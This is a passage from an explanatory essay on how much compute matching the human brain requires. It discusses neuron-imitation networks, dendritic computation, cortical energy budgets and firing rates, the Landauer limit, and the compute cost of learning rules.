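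The compact version relies on information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and its accuracy dropped when the researchers ignored that order. All these networks imitate the same simulated rat cell, so a real neuron could still need a larger one. But nobody has shown that 5,329 parameters is the minimum, so a smaller network might also be enough for the simulated cell.

### How good an imitation has to be

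The AUC threshold of 0.991 is a choice, and much simpler models would meet a looser one. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) show how simple these models can be. They simulated a pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex, with more than 600 excitatory synapses, and adjusted its inputs until the voltage in its dendrites behaved as it does in recordings from living animals. Then they tried to predict the voltage at the cell body with models of increasing complexity.

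A weighted sum of the inputs, with or without a single nonlinearity for the whole cell, explained about 90 percent of the variation. Dividing the dendrites into as many as 23 subunits in six layers raised this only to 91.5 percent. The team also varied how often the inputs fired, how closely they were synchronised and how they clustered on the dendrites, and in all these conditions extra layers of subunits added at most 2 percentage points.

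Two other types of cell gave similar results. For a granule cell from the cerebellum, the most common type of neuron in the brain, a plain sum explained 95 percent of the variation. For a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, one nonlinearity explained 90 percent, and five subunits explained more than 95 percent.

These results are surprising because the simulated cells had strongly nonlinear dendrites. Ujfalussy and colleagues compared three versions of a cell that differed in the strength of their NMDA receptors relative to their AMPA receptors. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as an experimenter would in a brain slice, one version amplified its inputs, another roughly added them and the third damped them. Under lifelike input, the voltages of the three versions rose and fell almost together. The NMDA receptors still affected the voltage, mainly by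 making each input's effect larger and longer. A program can capture that by changing the weights and time constants in the sum, which takes little extra computation.

Sending every input through two parallel channels helped more than adding subunits. In a simplified cell, the fast channel had a time constant of about 6 milliseconds and the slow one about 26. This fits the ELM results, where a range of timescales also helped. A pyramidal cell seems to be hard to imitate partly because it retains its inputs for different lengths of time, and this kind of memory takes few operations.

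But predicting voltage is an easier test than predicting spikes. The researchers had switched off the cell's spiking mechanism, and they warn that the 5 to 10 percent they could not explain may matter for when spikes occur. Most of that unexplained part came from sodium spikes in the dendrites. They also did not simulate a layer 5 cell, where calcium spikes play a larger role.

Other work also suggests a moderate amount of structure. Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues (2019) found that a neuron has substantially fewer independent compartments than branches, and that the number of compartments changes with the neuron's input. *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* presents a way to build models at any level of spatial detail, and reports that a few compartments reproduce many standard dendritic computations.

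Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, kept the single point and changed how inputs combine there. In slices of rat hippocampus, they activated an excitatory and an inhibitory input on the same dendrite, first separately and then together. A standard point neuron adds the two currents, but in the real cell the combined current differed from the sum. One extra conductance accounted for most of the difference:

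Δg = α x g_E x g_I

Here g_E and g_I are the conductances of the two inputs as seen from the cell body. The coefficient α depends on where the synapses are and when they are active, but not on how strong they are. The formula explained 87 percent of the variation in the averaged measurements when the inputs arrived together, and 76 percent when the inhibition came 20 milliseconds earlier. In a detailed simulation the fit was nearly perfect. If both inputs arrive at the cell body, α is zero and the ordinary point neuron model is correct.

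Li and colleagues extended the rule to many inputs, and their model could then detect coincidences and the direction of a sequence of inputs. However, a "point neuron" of this kind can still need a lot of compute. A cell with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs. At 3 FLOP per pair every millisecond, that takes 1.5 x 10^9 FLOP/s, only about twelve times less than the seven-layer network. Most pairs are inactive at any moment, though. If each input fires once a second and its effect lasts 20 milliseconds, about 20 inputs are active at a time, and their 190 pairs take about 6 x 10^5 FLOP/s. Estimates for the same equations can therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on whether the program computes the inactive pairs. Li and colleagues' simulation used AMPA receptors for excitation, so it is weaker evidence about NMDA spikes.

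### Does a millisecond matter?

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether the exact times of spikes carry information or only the number of spikes over some period does. Whether the brain needs the accuracy of the larger networks depends partly on the answer.

Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. A neuron's spikes usually vary from one presentation of the same stimulus to the next, and some devices that read signals from the brain use spike counts over 20 or 100 milliseconds. When researchers disturbed a single spike out of millions in a simulated network, the whole network was firing in a different pattern within half a second. Real neurons are noisy enough to shift spikes all the time, so a brain that depended on the exact pattern would constantly make errors. But some sensory systems, such as the owl's hearing, clearly use spike timing to the millisecond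 or better.

Settling that dispute still wouldn't tell a modeller how closely to match the rates. The natural standard is whether the model neuron can perform the real neuron's function, but in most of the brain nobody knows what that function is. A high average score can be misleading, which Carlsmith compares to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus gave him the example of a model of the visual system that scores well but fails to detect a tiger hiding in the bushes.

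In one circuit whose function researchers know, accuracy for each cell matters less than one might expect. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of such a circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce very similar rhythms. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautioned that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't reproduce. So a model can seem adequate on the main task but fail when conditions change.

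### Supercomputers and hurricanes

Even if predicting a neuron took 10^10 FLOP/s and every spike mattered, the neuron couldn't necessarily do everything a network of that size can do. Carlsmith gives the counterexample that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't be used to run the supercomputer's other programs.

One of the locust's neurons helps it jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the complicated electrical behaviour of the cell's dendrites and body carries out a few mathematical operations: logarithm, multiplication and addition. A computer can do these directly, without simulating the electrical behaviour.

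Neurons learn, so it matters how many functions one cell could take on. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, learning changes only the synapses, which correspond to the network's input layer, while the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed physics. Their simulated neuron has 1,278 synapses. If each stores 5 bits, the cell has about 6,400 adjustable bits, whereas the network's 9 million weights would hold about 70 million bits at 8 bits each. The cell can therefore take on only a tiny fraction of the functions that the network could learn. Real neurons can have 10,000 synapses, and learning may also change the dendrites themselves, but neither seems likely to close a 10,000-fold gap.

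A fixed part can still be useful, as the wiring of a chip is. The dendrites might perform an elaborate operation that helps the cell regardless of what its synapses have learned. To find out, researchers have to test neurons, or good models of them, on tasks.

Spieler and colleagues tested the ELM neuron on several tasks, although they were mainly interested in it as a tool for machine learning. In one task, Pathfinder, the model receives an image one pixel at a time and must tell whether a path connects two dots. An ELM neuron got about 72 percent right with 150 memory units, 63 percent with 25 and 57 percent with 10, where guessing would get about 50. Imitating the pyramidal cell takes roughly 10 to 20 units, so a model about as complex as the cell did only a little better than chance. The comparison is loose, since cortical neurons didn't evolve to judge long sequences of pixels. Spieler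 and colleagues also trained the model with a method that real neurons probably can't use, and they warn against drawing conclusions from these tasks about what a single neuron can learn.

### Teaching a neuron to read digits

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: using the trained network to teach the neuron a task that such a network can do, like classifying handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. In a 2021 paper, Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording asked a similar question, whether one neuron might solve machine-learning problems through successive computations along its dendrites. Spieler and colleagues cite that paper among the work that likens a neuron to a multilayer network.

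Carlsmith thought that if a real neuron learned a task that people believed to need a very large network, this would be very strong evidence for high estimates. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits. In the 2026 TwinProp study, a simulated cell learned to classify images and sounds in a version of the test. The test is much harder to run on a living cell. When Carlsmith wrote, researchers could activate chosen synapses in a slice but couldn't apply arbitrary patterns of input across a whole dendritic tree.

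Recognizing handwritten digits is also too easy a task to settle the question. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained ten model neurons, one for each digit, on the standard set of handwritten digits. Each neuron had six dendritic compartments, with 25 excitatory and 25 inhibitory contacts on each. The neurons learned to respond most to their own digits, but a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the pixels, did better.

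The images in that set have 784 pixels, so a linear unit needs about 1,600 FLOP to score one image for one digit. At ten images a second, it needs 1.6 x 10^4 FLOP/s, about as much as Izhikevich's spiking model and a million times less than the seven-layer network. Even if a living neuron could recognise a digit, that would support the high estimate only if the neuron did much better than the linear unit.

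### The grain of the description

How complicated a cell looks also depends on what the observer records about its inputs. Dehghani illustrates this with three interacting switches. About 97 percent of the time, at the interaction strength Dehghani chose, the first switch is on if the other two match and off if they differ. An observer who looked at only two of the switches, whichever two they were, would see no relationship between them.

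If an observer records the first switch and whether the other two match, the three-way interaction becomes a simple relation between two quantities, which share 0.823 bits of information. If the observer instead records whether the other two are both on, the two quantities share only 0.261 bits, even though the switches behave the same way.

Dehghani's imaginary neuron with six inputs also looks simpler when the observer records it in less detail. A simple model captures 55 percent of the predictive information when the observer records each input separately, and 81.3 percent when the observer records the neuron's two branches instead.

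Giving the ELM neuron the total input for each stretch of dendrite, instead of each input separately, cut its parameters about sevenfold. The size of a network that imitates a neuron therefore partly measures how well its designers described the inputs.

Dehghani's warning about the "denominator trap" is mostly for people who believe neurons are simple. A simple model can capture a larger share of the information that a cell's inputs carry about its output because a coarser description has discarded most of that information. Suppose the inputs carry 1 bit of information about the output and a simple model captures 0.55 bits. If a coarser description preserves only 0.1 bits and the model captures 0.099 bits, the share rises from 55 to 99 percent while the predictions become much worse.

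This is a good reason to distrust some claims of simplicity, but it doesn't undermine the two main results above, because neither used a measure that improves when a model discards useful information. Ujfalussy and colleagues measured how much of the cell's entire voltage variation their models explained, and Spieler and colleagues scored their predictions against all of the cell's spikes.

### When dendrites help a trained network

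For an AI forecast, it may be more useful to ask how much a network gains when its units have dendrites. If a network with dendrites needs far fewer units to do the same task, each unit does the work of many simple ones, however easy or hard it is to imitate.

Safaai and colleagues tested this with a system called DendriNet. Each compartment of a DendriNet neuron combines excitation E, inhibition I and the weighted output C of the branches beyond it. The researchers compared two rules for doing so:

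additive: E - I + C

shunting: (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G)

where G is the total strength of the connections from those further branches. The shunting rule imitates the way inhibitory channels let current leak out of a real dendrite. In a tip branch, where C and G are zero, an excitation of 2 gives 0.67 with no inhibition and 0.33 with an inhibition of 3. Either way, the result then passes through an S-shaped curve.

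They trained populations of up to 64 such neurons to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. Each neuron had 120 compartments, which they arranged either as 120 branches attached directly to the cell body or in two, three or four levels of branching. The number of contacts and trainable parameters stayed the same, so the comparison isolated the effect of branching depth.

Greater depth gave no benefit on clean images. Neurons that spread their inputs over many compartments did better than neurons without dendrites, but mainly in small populations. At 64 neurons with 1,200 contacts each, there was only a small gain under the additive rule and no clear gain under the shunting rule. Having each branch sample one local part of the image also helped.

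Depth was more useful when the images were noisy, because deeper neurons with the shunting rule kept more of their accuracy. The additive rule worked better when the researchers changed the overall brightness by a large factor. In a larger test, shunting and learned sparse connections let a smaller network perform about as well as the dense layers it replaced.

These results suggest that dendrites are useful in particular conditions, and that adding more neurons can provide some of the same benefits. They give little support to the idea that each neuron computes as much as a seven-layer network. However, DendriNet has no spikes, and its synapses lack the voltage-dependent NMDA currents that were the main reason the pyramidal cell was hard to imitate.

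### Experiments that would decide it

Researchers could most cleanly test how accurate an imitation needs to be by training a network of detailed model neurons to do a task, then replacing the neurons with imitations that use less and less compute until performance drops. Ujfalussy and colleagues suggest something similar, using their simple models in simulations that aim to reproduce the recorded activity of real networks. If an imitation at 10^4 FLOP/s kept the network working, the ELM neuron's extra accuracy would be unnecessary for that task. If the ELM neuron failed where the seven-layer network succeeded, the evidence for the high estimate would be much stronger.

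A second test would compare networks with and without dendrites at the same total compute. Dendrites add connections, so *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* matches the two kinds of network by their number of weights. A layer of D point neurons that each receive D inputs has D² weights. If each neuron has K branches and every branch receives every input, the layer has K times as many weights, so it must shrink to D/√K neurons with D/√K inputs each. For example, eight point neurons with eight inputs each match four dendritic neurons with four inputs and four branches each, since both layers have 64 weights. To justify 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, dendritic networks would have to match point-neuron networks many thousands of times their size, on tasks that people care about.

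Finally, the low figures for a layer 5 cell all come from imitating a simulation, so someone would have to record nearly all the inputs to a living pyramidal cell along with its spikes, and find the program that predicts the spikes with the least compute. The same recordings would allow a harder version of the digit test, on a task where the best weighted sum fails and the most efficient known program needs roughly 10^9 FLOP per answer. A cell that solved such a task in a tenth of a second would be doing the equivalent of 10^10 FLOP/s.

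## What the brain's energy supply rules out

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy an adult's body uses at rest. This supply constrains estimates of the brain's compute in two ways. Every spike uses energy, so the supply limits how often neurons can fire and how many signals reach synapses. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which may limit how much the brain can compute.

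### What a spike costs

Neurons get the energy for most of their work from ATP, a molecule that cells make using energy from glucose and split to release that energy. After a spike, a pump in the membrane pushes out the sodium ions that entered, splitting one ATP for every three ions. Researchers can therefore estimate how much ATP a spike uses by estimating how many sodium ions enter and dividing by three.

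*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how much energy a spike uses in the rodent cortex. A typical spike travels along 4 centimetres of axon. Charging that much membrane, plus the cell body and dendrites, takes at least 2.9 x 10^8 sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four because sodium and potassium channels are partly open at the same time and their currents work against each other. The cell uses one ATP to pump out every three sodium ions, which comes to 3.8 x 10^8 ATP. The spike then reaches about 8,000 synapses, and about a quarter of them release a packet of neurotransmitter. Each packet uses 1.6 x 10^5 ATP, mostly to pump ions back out of the receiving cell. This adds 3.3 x 10^8 ATP, for a total of 7.1 x 10^8 per spike.

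Between spikes, a neuron and its accompanying glial cell use 4.4 x 10^8 ATP per second to maintain their resting voltages. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that neurons fire four times a second, the highest average in the rat recordings they used. At that rate, spikes take 47 percent of the energy spent on signalling, the effects of neurotransmitter on receiving cells take 34 percent, and maintaining resting voltages takes 13 percent.

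At four spikes per second, signaling would use 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute, and upkeep such as making proteins would add about 10. The sum, about 40, falls within the range of 33 to 50 measured in rats. This match is only moderate evidence for four spikes per second, though, because an error in the estimated energy used per spike could cancel an error in the firing rate.

### How often human neurons can fire

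Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, ran the calculation in the other direction, starting from the energy that the human cortex uses and working out the firing rate it can support:

1. From measurements of glucose use, the cortex makes about 3.4 x 10^21 ATP per minute.
2. The pump uses about half of this, 1.7 x 10^21.
3. Maintaining the resting potentials of neurons and glia takes 1.3 x 10^21, which leaves 3.9 x 10^20 for spikes.
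4. Pumping back the ions that one spike moves costs 2.2 x 10^9 ATP. Shared among 1.9 x 10^10 neurons, the remaining energy supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second.

Maintaining resting potentials uses 38 percent of the cortex's energy, and the ion movements from spikes use 13 percent. Most of the rest goes to processes unrelated to signalling. A human spike, including neurotransmitter release and recycling, uses 2.4 x 10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as a rat spike, because a human neuron has longer branches and about 17,500 synapses.

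The answer is sensitive to errors because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the pump uses 40 percent of the ATP instead of half, the average falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and if it uses 60 percent, the average rises to 0.30. Lennie also combined several assumptions that reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available, such as thicker axons that would use less energy than they appear to, less reliable synapses and higher glucose use. Even then the average was only 0.94 spikes per second.

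Thicker axons save energy in this calculation because Lennie kept their total volume fixed, which makes them shorter.

Later findings push the estimate in both directions. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, sodium entry during a spike is only about 25 percent above the theoretical minimum, not four times the minimum. With that figure, Lennie's budget needs only about 1.5 x 10^9 ATP per spike for ion pumping, and the average rate rises to about 0.23. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that both budgets assumed synapses release neurotransmitter too rarely and so underestimated the energy used in signalling. Lennie assumed that half of all signals fail; if only a fifth fail, the rate drops to 0.12.

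A larger uncertainty is whether human spikes use 3.3 times as much energy as rat spikes. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A human neuron thus has about as much energy available as a rat neuron, and if its spikes use more, it has to fire less often. If human neurons had the same energy needs as rat neurons, the energy supply Lennie estimated would support about 1.5 spikes per second. That rate is probably too high, since human neurons have more synapses.

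With any of these corrections, the average firing rate is still far below the 100 spikes per second used in many older brain-compute estimates. At that rate, the cortex would need about 79 times its normal energy. Even an average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body normally uses. The energy supply allows only a small fraction of neurons to fire 100 times a second at any one time. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for about 1 in 312 neurons to send one at once, provided all the others stay silent.

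The correction carries straight through to estimates that count signals at synapses:

| Average spikes per second | Signals per second, 10^14 synapses | Signals per second, 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (older assumption) | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 1.5 (human energy supply, rat costs) | 1.5 x 10^14 | 1.5 x 10^15 |
| 0.94 (Lennie's high case) | 9 x 10^13 | 9 x 10^14 |
| 0.16 (Lennie's main estimate) | 1.6 x 10^13 | 1.6 x 10^14 |

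Replacing 100 with 0.94 lowers the estimate about 100-fold, and replacing it with 0.16, about 600-fold. Lennie's rates apply only to the cortex, so using them for the whole brain assumes that neurons elsewhere don't fire much more often.

The correction for low firing rates doesn't change estimates that count computation for every millisecond, such as the one from the seven-layer network. Low firing rates do, however, suggest that the network was trained on unusually high levels of input. At an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, 17,500 synapses receive about 2,800 spikes per second in total, while the simulated cell received up to 16,000. A cell taking part in a task may still receive far more than the average.

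### Moving signals and combining them

Attwell, Laughlin and Lennie divided the brain's energy use among cellular processes. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, instead divided it between computation and communication. They define computation as the work a neuron does to combine its inputs until it fires. They count spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication because these carry the result to other cells.

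*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises accounts of the brain's energy use that start with 17 watts of glucose. The brain doesn't oxidise about 11 percent of this and loses 8.9 watts as heat, which leaves about 6.2 watts of ATP. Of that, 3.1 watts go to the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, and 1.85 watts go to white matter, the bundles of long axons.

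In the 2020 version, computation in the cortex used 0.2 watts and communication used more than 20 times as much. A revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), put computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) repeats this ratio, and the 2026 study of sleep-like plasticity uses the same estimates to calculate how much energy simulated neurons use. If spikes take less energy than older budgets assumed, communication may use somewhat less than 3.5 watts, but even half that amount would be more than 17 times the energy used by computation.

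The ratio depends on what Levy and Calvert count as computation. A synapse that releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, and more strongly for some inputs than others, could reasonably count as part of the computation, as it does in Carlsmith's estimate.

Computers also spend much more energy moving data than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. It argues that networks with active dendrites could save energy by communicating less. If biological dendrites evolved partly for that reason, their complexity may reflect the energy neurons use to communicate as well as the difficulty of the brain's tasks.

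### How many bits 20 watts can erase

The second use of the energy supply starts from thermodynamics. A bit of memory can be in one of two states. Resetting it to zero, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state where there were two. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this loss of entropy by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per bit, known as the Landauer limit, is

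k x T x ln 2 = 1.38 x 10^-23 x 310 x 0.693 ≈ 3 x 10^-21 joules.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is body temperature in kelvin. The air may be colder, but the brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, so their temperature is the one that matters. Dividing the supply by the cost per bit gives

20 / (3 x 10^-21) ≈ 7 x 10^21 bit erasures per second.

In 2016 Sandberg gave a higher limit, 1.6 x 10^22, because he used a lower energy figure, 1.3 x 10^-21 joules per bit. A difference in temperature can't explain the lower energy figure, since the brain would have to be at about -137 degrees Celsius. The most likely explanation is that he used the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, which is 0.693. Making that substitution reproduces both of his numbers.

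The true limit is probably lower than 7 x 10^21 erasures per second. *Brain Efficiency*, a forum post, points out that the simple formula holds only for erasures that take unlimited time or fail half the time, so fast, reliable erasure takes more energy. Much of the 20 watts also never reaches the neurons' signalling machinery. If we count only the 6.2 watts of ATP in Levy and Calvert's energy accounts, the limit falls to about 2 x 10^21.

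### From erasures to FLOP

A limit on how many bits the brain can erase caps the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if we assume that matching it takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased. Carlsmith splits this assumption into two claims, that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about that operation.

The first claim can fail because some computations erase nothing. Adding 58 and 23 to get 81 normally destroys information, since many pairs of numbers add up to 81. If the computer keeps the 58, it can recover the 23, so it has lost nothing and the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for the addition. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps like this, using modestly more time and memory. Christiano noted that if evolution had access to useful reversible mechanisms, brains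 might have relied on them from the start.

The brain looks like a poor candidate for reversible computing. A reversible computer needs parts that lose almost no energy as heat, while neurons are warm, fairly large, and dependent on diffusion, which always increases entropy. By Lennie's figures, a spike uses enough energy to erase nearly 90 billion bits at the Landauer limit. Divided among 17,500 synapses, that is still about 5 million bits for each signal. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, nevertheless thought some processes in the brain might come close to reversibility. Biology can also be very efficient, as in the machinery that builds proteins, which uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum.

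Brains probably also need to discard information. The physicist Jess Riedel gave Carlsmith the example of dodging a rock. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to move left or right.

The second claim can fail because some physical processes use little energy but take many FLOP to simulate. When two currents meet in a dendrite, they add up without any circuit for addition. By one estimate, an analog circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. Simulating a dendrite in shorter time steps also takes more FLOP, although the dendrite itself uses no more energy. The Landauer limit therefore can't cap the FLOP needed to simulate a brain at every level of detail. At most, it caps the FLOP needed to do the brain's tasks, if one FLOP can replace whatever a neuron does with the minimum energy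 needed to erase one bit.

Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought this was true with orders of magnitude to spare. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected computing systems to erase about one bit per operation. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 x 10^20 of them per second, so on that view 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it.

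Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough. But he found the evidence that the brain's hardware is wasteful more persuasive than the arguments about erasing bits, and that evidence hardly depends on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If neurons use billions of times that minimum on a spike, we can infer little from the limit about what they compute.

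### Running the deep network on 20 watts

The brain's energy supply provides a check on the estimate of 2 x 10^21 FLOP/s, which comes from imitating every neuron with a seven-layer network. The result depends on how many bits each FLOP erases.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Basis | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts | Watts needed for 2 x 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One erasure for each FLOP | 7 x 10^21 | 6 |
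| 8 | Two 8-bit numbers replaced by one | 9 x 10^20 | 50 |
| 512 | Most efficient known design for an 8-bit digital multiplier | 10^19 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | One erasure for each transistor in an ordinary 8-bit multiplier | 2 x 10^18 | 18,000 |

At one erasure per FLOP, the deep-network figure would take nearly all of the brain's 6.2 watts of ATP. At 8 erasures per FLOP it would need more than the brain supplies, and with the digital multiplier it would need 150 times the supply. Half of the network's operations are additions, which erase fewer bits than multiplications, so the figures in the last two rows are too high by up to a factor of two. The cortex-only figure of 3 x 10^20 FLOP/s needs about 7 watts at 8 erasures per FLOP and about 450 watts with the multiplier.

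All of these numbers assume hardware at the Landauer limit, which no computer approaches. Each FLOP on a V100 chip uses about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. At the V100's efficiency, 20 watts would support only about 7 x 10^12 FLOP/s.

The brain therefore can't be carrying out the seven-layer network's arithmetic the way a digital computer would. If it did the equivalent by other means, each ATP would have to do the work of about ten FLOP, and in a neuron one ATP typically supplies the energy to pump out three sodium ions. It seems implausible that the brain gets that much useful computing from each ATP. Simulating the brain's physics could quite possibly take that many FLOP, though, because a program has to calculate a dendrite's voltages step by step, while the dendrite itself uses no extra energy to follow the same equations.

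Beniaguev and colleagues' network may well need 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate a cell that runs on about a billionth of a watt. The comparison with the cell's energy supply doesn't refute that result, but it does undermine treating the network's FLOP count as the amount of computing the cell does.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) takes a similar step and concludes that the brain is close to the physical limit. It estimates the brain's maximum at 6.24 x 10^18 FLOP/s and assumes that each FLOP involves two 64-bit numbers and erases 128 bits, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. The paper allots about 3 watts to computing and communication, so the brain appears to use only 1.26 times the minimum. Levy and Calvert, by contrast, found that neurons use about 10^8 times the ideal amount of energy per bit. They counted the information a neuron handles, at least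 7 bits per second during activity, whereas the 2025 calculation counts the bits a digital computer would erase while doing the arithmetic assigned to the brain. The brain appears efficient because of the arithmetic the paper assigns to it, and choosing 32-bit numbers would have halved the minimum.

Imitating every neuron with the much smaller ELM neuron would fit within the brain's energy supply. It takes about 2 x 10^18 FLOP/s, which needs about 3 watts at the Landauer limit, even with the 8-bit digital multiplier.

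## Whether learning, chemical signals and glial cells need more compute

Neurons change with experience, many release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and glial cells respond to what neurons do. A simulation that left all of this out might fail badly, but a process can matter a great deal and still take little compute. If a surge of noradrenaline makes every neuron in a region easier to excite, a program can represent the surge with one number for the whole region. Carlsmith therefore asks how much each process would add to the compute needed for ordinary signals between neurons. He thinks none would add much, though he counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

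### What a learning rule takes

Many tasks, such as tying shoes, need little learning once a person knows how to do them. But the brain also learns new skills, so a compute estimate that covers all of its tasks has to include learning. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith compared several candidate learning rules.

Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it connects, often combined with a signal such as reward. One version is

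new weight = old weight + η x reward x (sender's activity) x (receiver's activity)

where η sets the speed of learning. This takes three multiplications and one addition, or 4 FLOP. Carlsmith gives 3 to 5 FLOP per update.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, compares a network's output with the desired output, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Carlsmith estimates that this takes about twice the compute of running the network without learning, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward one. A stricter count gives three times, because each weight needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to carry the error through the weight and another to work out how the weight should change.

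| Learning rule | Compute | What experts told Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 3 to 5 FLOP per update | Zador expected the general outline to be right |
| Keeping random changes that lead to reward | Less than 2 times a static network | Blake Richards thought people learn from less data than this needs |
| Gradient descent | About 2 times a static network | Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Richards favoured figures in this range |
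| Second-order gradient descent | Far more | Christiano thought it very implausible in a brain |

Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, meaning how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. A full version needs a number for every pair of weights, or 10^28 numbers for 10^14 synapses. Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain does this.

A more serious reason to raise the estimate is that if simple synapses change easily enough to learn, new experiences overwrite old memories. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed that each synapse has several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that it can respond quickly and still keep a trace of the past. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much compute as a synapse with one variable. In 2018 Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables per synapse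 to an artificial learning system, which increased its running time by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

The low end seems more plausible to me than it first appears, because slow variables don't need frequent updates. If each variable changes half as fast as the one before it, a program can update it half as often. The whole chain then takes less than twice the compute of the fastest variable (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2).

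Many other changes in the brain are too rare or slow to need much compute. Adult humans grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. If 5 percent of 10^15 human synapses turned over in that time, there would be about 4 x 10^7 changes per second. Using a million FLOP to model each change would take only 4 x 10^13 FLOP/s. Chemical reactions inside synapses often take seconds, and even rapid gene activation can take minutes.

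A synapse that rarely changes strength may still have to keep a record of recent spikes, because some forms of learning depend on whether two cells fired within a few milliseconds of each other. If that record fades at a known rate, a program can wait until the next spike to calculate its value. If it depends on the dendrite's changing voltage, or on several chemicals that react with one another, the program may have to update it constantly.

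Kording raised another possibility, that neurons tune their ion channels as well as their synapses. A cell has many more channels than synapses, so modeling this could take much more compute if the cell adjusted each channel separately. If it adjusted only the density of each channel type on each branch, the model would have far fewer quantities to track. Ten channel types on a hundred branches make 1,000 quantities, which is fewer than the several thousand or more synapses on a cortical neuron.

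Carlsmith settled on 1 to 100 FLOP for learning each time a spike reaches a synapse. Several experts were sympathetic to this range, and Sarpeshkar had allowed at least 10 FLOP. Other experts were agnostic or open to much higher numbers.

### Dendrites as a way to learn

Learning may also explain why neurons have such elaborate branches. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that dendrites are necessary because they give each synapse the information it needs to learn. They don't rely on likening a neuron to a deep network because, as they point out, this doesn't show that networks of such neurons can do anything that networks of point neurons can't.

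Gradient descent has to deliver a specific error signal to every weight. A computer can do this by sending errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, but synapses mostly carry signals one way. Chemicals such as dopamine can signal whether things went well or badly overall, but they act slowly and reach many cells at once. A dendrite can hold a separate signal for its own cell, at about the speed of ordinary neural activity.

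A model that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn published in 2014 shows how this could work. Each neuron has two compartments, a dendrite and a cell body. The dendrite's voltage serves as a prediction of how fast the cell will fire, while a teaching signal pushes the cell body towards the right rate. Each synapse on the dendrite then changes by

η x (actual firing rate - predicted firing rate) x (sender's firing rate).

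If the dendrite predicts 5 spikes per second and the teaching signal raises the rate to 8, the active synapses strengthen in proportion to the difference of 3, and they stop changing once the prediction matches the actual rate.

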